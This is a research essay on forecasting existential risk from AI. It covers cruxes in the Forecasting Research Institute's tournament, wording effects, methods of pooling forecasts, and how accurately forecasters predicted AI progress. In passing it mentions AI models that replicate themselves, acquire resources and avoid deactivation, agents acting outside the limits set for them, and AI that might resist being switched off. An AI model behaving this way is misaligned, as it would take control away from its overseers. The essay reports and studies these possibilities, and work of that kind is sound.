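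The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Emma and Frank are now 19.8 percentage points apart. If the event happens, they will be 35.9 points apart, and if it doesn't, 13.9. Because they also disagree about how likely the event is, FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 12%. The expected gap is then about 16.5 points, a sixth smaller than it is now. The gap narrows only if the event doesn't happen, because Emma then becomes less worried. The value of discrimination is negative if the answer is expected to widen the gap.

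### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The crux that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One of two nearly identical versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

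The pair with the median value of discrimination, whom FRI calls Blake and Yael, initially differed by 22.7 points. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely change his estimate whatever METR found. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if METR found the abilities or lower it to 19.4% if it did not. The gap would then grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. The pair's compromise probability for the finding was 22%, so a simple average gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

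A sceptic's forecast today has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts she may hold later. If she now says 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to saying 1% or more later. In fact, the median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance.

The two sides also disagreed about what events would mean. A crux is good for narrowing a disagreement when both people would draw the same conclusion from an event but differ about whether it will happen. The METR question only partly fits. Some concerned participants would be more worried by a positive finding because it would show that danger was coming sooner. Others would be relieved that testers had caught it or that governments now had a reason to act. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only barely. Participants split even more evenly over whether a year of 15% world economic growth before 2070 would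 be a bad sign. Ten would raise their forecasts, eight would lower them and four would not change them.

The group medians for five of the questions show how differently the two sides would react:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
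| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

For the concerned group, the most informative 2030 question was whether some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would become less worried. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters, so each group would be most informed by people like themselves. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would also be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and in that case the concerned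 participant would become a little more worried while the sceptic's view would stay the same.

Neither American growth nor mandatory government testing of AI models before release would change the median forecast in either group. Participants may still have thought testing useful. Most seem to have considered everything the event would reveal, and a government might pass such a law because AI had become more frightening.

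The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not ask how people would respond to several surprises together, which might change their views much more. FRI also points out that two people who disagree this strongly are unlikely to find a single question that would make their views converge, since they would probably disagree less already if one existed.

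### Warning signs from expert interviews

A companion project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, named an event that would change it, and usually named later events that would change it further. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a sequence, with a branch for each outcome and a new probability at the end of each branch.

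The interviews yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute on each question, then studied a shortlist more carefully. Among questions resolving by 2030, they found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites.

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm. Their most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. This question was 6.3% as informative as an oracle would be. Among the 2030 questions, the most informative for both the superforecasters and a separate group of concerned experts was whether AI systems would cut many people off from their money,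 the vote, the internet, housing or jobs.

The concerned experts would learn most from the question of whether, in 2070, the world will still lack a highly general AI that also does well on alignment tests. If it does, they would become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters imagined a world without AI that advanced, aligned or not, whereas an expert who expects advanced AI by 2070 would imagine a world full of unaligned systems.

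These rankings are uncertain because only four to six experts answered each question, and the differences between questions' average ratings were not statistically significant in either group. The superforecasters' high score for the loss of access to money and votes came largely from one person, who gave it a 0.5% chance but would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

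Seven of the project's superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI in July 2023 and again in early 2024. Two raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and five kept theirs the same. The increases may have come from news about AI or from the second survey, which made people think through 16 combinations of warning signs.

Those answers came too early to show how forecasters have reacted to more recent evidence on the METR crux. Tests in 2025 and 2026 have shown AI agents working alone for much longer than the models of 2023 could, and sometimes acting outside the limits set for them. Parts of the crux therefore look less unlikely than they did to the median sceptic. But the answer is positive only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities in the wild, and success at one of them in a test does not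 establish that. FRI would have to ask the same people the original questions again to find out whether the new evidence has changed anyone's view.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' expectations for the longer run were closer in some ways. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also roughly agreed about the chance of something terrible over the next thousand years. FRI asked about a group of outcomes that included AI causing extinction, halving the population, or reducing people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. These are the medians:

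| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't sum because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected the danger to come soon, if it came at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over centuries.

The similar totals can't show that the groups would agree about extinction over a longer period, because the question also covers milder outcomes. The sceptics gave all the outcomes it covers a combined 7.6% probability before 2100, but existential catastrophe only 0.12%, so most of the risk they saw this century was of outcomes humanity would survive. They even gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% against 2%) to a collapse in well-being through human misuse of AI.

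FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think the change would necessarily be bad.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100 but not to take over for another 350 years. They said the last few per cent of tasks might be both the hardest and the most important, as with self-driving cars. They also thought power over the physical world would require robots, which tend to lag behind software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared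 with 4% in the concerned group. FRI based this account on written comments and three follow-up calls, and calls it preliminary.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, where the sceptics wanted real examples.

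Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One observed that the concerned group may trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which could just be special pleading. Another thought the difference might follow from the positions themselves, because someone who expects a break from the past has to explain why it will come, usually in several steps, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. The institute could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the same people long arguments about other subjects and checking whether those who find them persuasive forecast well.

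*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar division among 111 survey respondents, most of them academics in machine learning. One cluster saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as a potential agent that might resist. Differences in knowledge of AI safety research may help explain the division, since respondents who knew less about it tended to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

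Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and about 9% of the sample worked on it professionally. Only a tenth of those he emailed responded. The link between familiarity and scepticism was also weak in some cases. One example is familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. It had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

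Field also gave his respondents a short passage to read, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. The sceptics of 2023 faced a much stronger test. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's main arguments, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

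## How question wording and averaging change the number

People may respond differently to a probability written as 0.1% than to the same probability written as one in a thousand. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader said that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels like a low estimate, while one in a thousand feels like a high one. FRI had tested the effect of wording on members of the public as part of the 2022 tournament project, and the size of the effect surprised its staff.

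### Percentages and odds

FRI asked the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or one in 20. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 15 million or one in 30 million, depending on the account. Either way, the new wording made the estimate roughly a million times smaller.

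Most respondents had probably never put a number on human extinction before. If so, neither median reflects a belief they already held, and the wording may have suggested a range for their answers. People usually see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore say 1% when asked for a percentage and one in ten million when asked for odds, and feel that both answers express the same view.

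The examples may have lowered the estimates more than the switch from percentages to odds did. FRI changed both together, so its experiment can't separate their effects. Readers of the announcement suggested an experiment that could. One group would answer in percentages after seeing that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 0.0003% and that a random newborn has a 0.00001% chance of becoming US president. Another would answer in odds after seeing mostly common events, such as the one-in-six chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the drop, the group answering in percentages should give the lower estimates.

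The form of a question can also affect which danger looks greater. When the public was asked for percentages, the median estimate of the chance of causing extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear weapons. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a different public sample in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The two results are compatible if most people think nuclear war is slightly more likely but round both risks to the same small percentage.

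### Would experts be affected too?

The experiment covered only the public. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought through their views on the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how much smaller the effect would be. The reader who had raised the question replied that an effect much smaller than a millionfold could still be large. Suppose that asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median for AI extinction by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. Both groups would be far less affected than the public, but the experts' 3% would become three in a million and the superforecasters' 0.38% about four in a million, eliminating the gap between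 them. There is no evidence that the effect is anywhere near that large for either group. FRI could measure it fairly cheaply by randomly assigning experts to one format or the other.

Before they answered, the tournament's participants also saw background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that many colleagues had taken the 10% estimates as the pessimists' position and didn't want to seem more extreme. This could have pulled the experts towards 5%. But the superforecasters received the same list and their final estimates were more than ten times lower, so the list can't have determined the answers by itself.

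Some participants made mistakes unrelated to anchoring. One remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. This participant didn't know whether FRI had removed such answers.

Forecasts about nuclear war suggest that even good forecasters may pay too little attention to the size of the event in the question. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. In a separate survey, another group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The groups and deadlines differed, so no forecaster was necessarily inconsistent, but one would expect an eightyfold difference in the death toll to outweigh five extra years. Both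 groups may have been giving their general sense of the chance of a terrible nuclear war.

### How much members of the same group disagree

FRI published the tournament participants' raw answers. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Six of the 88 superforecasters answered exactly zero.

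A range from highest to lowest depends on only two people, so leaving out the extremes is more informative. The table covers everyone who answered, superforecasters and experts together, and excludes zeros except in the last row. The probabilities are converted from annual rates and rounded.

| Extinction by 2100 | From AI | From nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers were below | 0.0001% | 0.0007% |
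| Median | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% of answers were above | 37% | 4% |
| Highest answer | 92% | 50% |
| Answers of exactly zero | 7 of 163 | 10 of 161 |

Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the estimates for AI differed by a factor of about 400,000, compared with less than 6,000 for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' estimates for 2100 varied less than the superforecasters' did. Apart from two much lower answers, the experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Estimates from the 15 specialists in long-run threats to humanity varied even less, within one or two orders of magnitude, perhaps because people in that small field read the same arguments.

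The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, many more than their answers for 2100. A likely reason is that nearly all the 2030 probabilities are tiny, and people have little practice choosing between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Two forecasters who both think the event won't happen can easily give answers that differ by orders of magnitude.

By the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a forecast of exactly zero, so someone who meant it literally would have to keep denying the danger even as the catastrophe happened. The people who entered zero probably meant that the chance was too small to be worth writing down. That is reasonable, but whoever combines the forecasts still has to decide how to treat the zeros.

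### Three ways to combine forecasts

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by their number. The *geometric mean of odds*, which FRI used for pairs of forecasters in 2023, is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* forecasters' odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 30% becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the geometric mean is *o*, the combined probability is *o*/(1 + *o*).

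Suppose five panellists give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The median is 0.4% and the arithmetic mean is about 6.7%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0014, equivalent to a probability of about 0.14%. The highest of these summaries is nearly 50 times the lowest, even though all three use the same forecasts.

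The three methods also respond differently when a single panellist gives another answer:

| Panel | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.14% |
| 60% instead of 30% | 0.4% | 12.7% | 0.18% |
| 0.0000001% instead of 0.0001% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.035% |
| 1% instead of 0.4% | 1% | 6.8% | 0.17% |

A single extreme or exaggerated answer can't move the median far, and the median still works when some answers are zero. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If the panellist at 3% changed to 29%, the median would stay at 0.4%, even though two of the five panellists would now see a serious danger. In a small panel, the median can also jump when the middle panellist changes her mind, as the last row shows.

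A simple argument for the arithmetic mean comes from the rules of probability. Suppose a regulator thinks that one of the five panellists has the right probability but has no idea which. Her probability should be the average of the five, since she gives each of them a one-in-five chance of being right. She should therefore use 6.7%, even though four panellists think it too high, because she can't ignore a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 30%. Another advantage of the mean is that if every panellist's probabilities for two mutually exclusive disasters add up to her probability for either of them, the averages add up too, whereas medians often don't.

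The mean depends heavily on the most worried people. If one person in a panel of five answers 30%, the mean is at least 6%, whatever the others answer. Recruiting one more or one fewer alarmed expert could change the official risk severalfold. This is a serious drawback, given how much the 2022 results depended on whom FRI had invited.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when panellists receive new evidence. Suppose a laboratory test gives a result five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Anyone who accepts this should multiply her odds of catastrophe by five. The geometric mean then also rises fivefold, from 0.14% to about 0.7%, whether the regulator combines the forecasts before or after the panellists update. The arithmetic mean becomes 16.7% if the panellists update first, but 26.4% if the regulator averages first and then updates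 the 6.7% herself. The median, like the geometric mean, is the same in either order. However, the argument requires the panellists to agree about what the evidence means, and in 2023 the sceptics and the concerned group often didn't.

There is also some practical support for taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) includes a weighted version of this among the methods that draw good forecasts from a crowd. The weights might reflect past accuracy or performance on test questions. But the questions in such tournaments rarely call for an answer as low as one in a million. When answers differ as much as they did in 2022, the geometric mean is most sensitive to the smallest numbers, which people are probably worst at choosing. In the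 table, one panellist who makes an already tiny probability a thousand times smaller cuts the result to a quarter, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

The organisers therefore need a rule for handling zeros. Suppose a sixth person joins the original panel and answers zero. The geometric mean stays at 0.14% if the organisers drop that answer, falls to 0.04% if they replace it with one in a million, and falls to 0.001% if they use one in a quadrillion. Dropping the zero raises the result, even though it looks neutral, because it excludes the panel's most sceptical member.

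The averaging method made a large difference to the real forecasts too. Among the non-zero answers given in 2022 about AI extinction, expressed as risk per year, the arithmetic mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean was 22 times the geometric mean, a larger ratio than that between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100.

### Fixing the rule in advance

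Suppose a regulator decides to accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe and then commissions the panel of five. The regulator would allow the technology if it used the median or geometric mean of the forecasts, and forbid it if it used the arithmetic mean. An official who chose the method after seeing the forecasts could therefore choose the outcome and defend it with a respectable argument. She might do this in good faith, because the method that confirms what she already believes will tend to look the most sensible.

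A panel's organisers should choose and publish the pooling rule before seeing any answers. The rule has to cover answers of zero, incoherent answers, and whether superforecasters and experts count as one group or two. The organisers should also settle the answer format and any example events then, because these might change the result more than the pooling rule does. If they later switch from percentages to odds, nobody will be able to tell whether a fall in the estimate reflects safer technology or the new format.

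The best rule depends on what the regulator wants to know. A median describes a typical panellist's belief well. A regulator weighing expected deaths against the cost of a precaution has more reason to use the arithmetic mean, because most of the expected harm lies in the possibility that the worried minority is right. She can reduce disputes over the method by publishing every forecast anonymously, so that anyone who prefers another method can apply it.

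### Getting better answers about tiny probabilities

No pooling rule can correct answers that don't reflect what people think. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a long-known difficulty with very unlikely events. People usually treat such events as impossible, but tend to overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Asking the question may therefore change the belief the researcher wants to measure.

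Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the smaller figure as though it were the larger. A reader of Morris's post replied that the errors probably go mostly in one direction. He reasoned that people seldom think about one-in-a-hundred-million events, so they are more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than to make the opposite mistake, and a few errors in the other direction would have little effect on a median. If he is right, the usual forecasts already exaggerate the smallest risks. But his argument rests on intuition, and FRI wanted to settle the question by experiment.

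One method that FRI planned to test replaces the direct question with comparisons. The researcher names an event with a known probability, such as being struck by lightning, and asks whether the catastrophe is more or less likely. A few such comparisons can narrow the answer to a range without requiring anyone to invent a number. But familiar rare events may be what lowered the public's estimate a millionfold. If most of the comparisons are freak accidents, panellists could infer that extinction is similarly unlikely. It would be safer to include events across the full range of probabilities, from a coin toss to a newborn's chance of becoming president, and to give some panellists a different set to see whether their answers change.

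Readers suggested other formats. A panellist could first choose an order of magnitude, such as "between one in 100 and one in 1,000", and then pick a figure within it. Panellists wouldn't need to know how often lightning strikes people. The organisers could also show panellists what their answers imply. For example, if someone gives a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe and a 0.8% chance of a natural one, their answers imply that nature accounts for 80% of the danger. They may want to revise one of the numbers after seeing this.

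Another suggestion was to ask about several death tolls between the tournament's thresholds for catastrophe, 10% of people, and extinction, about 99.99994%. A forecaster asked about extinction may picture a disaster that kills 99.99% of people, but that would leave 800,000 survivors, too many to count as extinction. Questions about intermediate death tolls would make her notice the difference, and might lower her estimate for extinction considerably. Breaking extinction down into separate steps might do the same, though long chains of steps have problems of their own.

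There is better evidence about what improves ordinary forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) uses a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to study how much forecasters gain by stating exact probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most when forecasters were describing very small probabilities. This suggests that good forecasters know more about rare events than words like "remote" can convey. But his example of an important difference was between 5% and 2%, and forecasters who can make that distinction may not be able to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million.

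Training forecasters has a mixed record. In experiments from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares 214 newcomers to the same tournaments who received the training with 199 who did not. The trained forecasters wrote longer explanations but were not reliably more accurate. Their advantage in one season was small enough to be due to chance, and there was hardly any difference in the two later seasons. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest gain. An improvement of a few per cent in Brier score is also weak evidence that training improves estimates of tiny probabilities, because errors in those estimates barely affect the score.

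The essayist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors accused the superforecasting research programme of pretending that tournaments could measure the risk of rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the goal. They see the two approaches as complementary, because theirs is meant to predict events with few false alarms, while Taleb's accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. A panel on AI extinction uses people selected by Tetlock's approach for a problem better suited to Taleb's.

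Testing forecasters on real events this rare would take an impractical number of questions. Even if events that a forecaster gives a one-in-1,000 chance do happen that often, there is a 5% chance that none of 3,000 such events will occur. For one-in-a-million chances, the equivalent test would need three million questions. FRI therefore proposed simulated worlds, in which the researchers know the true probability because they wrote the rules. For example, they could describe a simulated power grid to forecasters, ask how often it will fail completely, and then run it millions of times. Good results would show that people can reason about very rare events when they know how the system works, but with AI the panellists disagree about how the system works.

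## How accurate the forecasters have been so far

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a report scoring 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The report lists 172 questions in total instead of 59, presumably because it counts each deadline separately. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

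### AI progress after 2022

FRI highlights four AI results. Three are language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

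| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because better language models explain most of them. A forecaster who did not foresee better language models would have been wrong several times for the same reason. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The evidence still favours the experts, but they too thought all four results unlikely.

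The superforecasters' first forecasts of MATH scores quickly proved too low. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who began commissioning forecasts of AI test scores in 2021, examined them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In July 2022, early in the tournament, the model Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Around that time, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. By June 2023 the best score had reached 69.6%.

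Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better at first simply because they heard about Minerva in time. A tournament participant commented on his post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If other experts had similar knowledge and used it, their advantage came partly from access to companies' results, and an outside panel without that access might not share it.

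### The other questions

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The superforecasters' poor AI forecasts may reflect a general expectation of slow change as much as any specific belief about AI.

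Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned either unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's success is little evidence that it can predict disasters, because it would give an AI catastrophe a probability of zero and be right every year until one happened.

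The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. When some people guess too high and others too low, many of their errors cancel in the median. But the median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

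### Have newer forecasts done better?

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have a better record on AI tests, at least over one year. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking its followers to predict the next year's results, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

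| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
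| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Respondents who answered late had some advantage because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. Respondents overall did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although the survey's starting figure was already out of date. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

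These results don't show that worried people forecast better than sceptics. The tournament's participants were predicting two or three years ahead, while the AI Digest's were predicting one, and few of the AI Digest's participants were sceptics. Among the AI Digest's participants, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

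FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also has some early results. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

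This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on FRI's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast for 2026 was about two. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get five or more right in about one attempt in six. The question also counted the best score of any model, so a lucky result was especially likely to decide it. Even so, a score that was forecast for 2030 arrived about five years early.

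In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open, with an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and only about 20 minutes below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

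The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this measure. Their median date for a model that could handle eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, but the 2026 panel has different members, and one measure is not enough to show that superforecasters have become less cautious in general.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Those records would show which of these sources to trust about the next two years of AI progress, but it is much less clear whether they would also show which to trust about a catastrophe.

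### Accuracy and opinions about risk

FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to identify whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust, so it compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who had forecast the past few years well were not systematically more or less worried than the others.

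A regulator therefore can't settle the disagreement by picking the people with the best short-run scores. If accuracy and opinions about risk are unrelated, keeping only the most accurate quarter of a panel should leave the median risk estimate roughly unchanged. The median would also be less stable because it would be based on fewer people.

The finding doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, which pulls correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation of that size could easily fail to be statistically significant. The scores also covered several subjects, so somebody who was right about AI and badly wrong about hydrogen would have looked average.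 A score for AI questions alone would test the idea more directly but depend on only a few results.

The same difficulty arises if a regulator consults an AI system instead of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which measures how well language models predict real events. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. A later FRI update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that the gap has probably closed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI compares improving models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Whoever is right, a good score on ForecastBench would make a model's estimate of extinction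 risk more credible than anyone else's only if short-run accuracy matters for such estimates.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their estimates of AI risk may also be too low, because faster progress brings dangerous AI closer. How much this matters depends on how much their low estimates were due to expecting slow progress.

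FRI asked about this in a survey after the 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", meaning that the world economy produces at least 15% more in some year than in any earlier year. Hadshar gives the medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts who answered:

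| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the tournament's published medians because it covers only people who also answered the later survey.

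Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the gap between superforecasters and experts from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about timing explain only part of it. If the results of 2025 convinced a typical superforecaster that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070, she would raise her estimate from 0.225% to 1% on these figures. That would still be half the experts' 2%, even though their estimate allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

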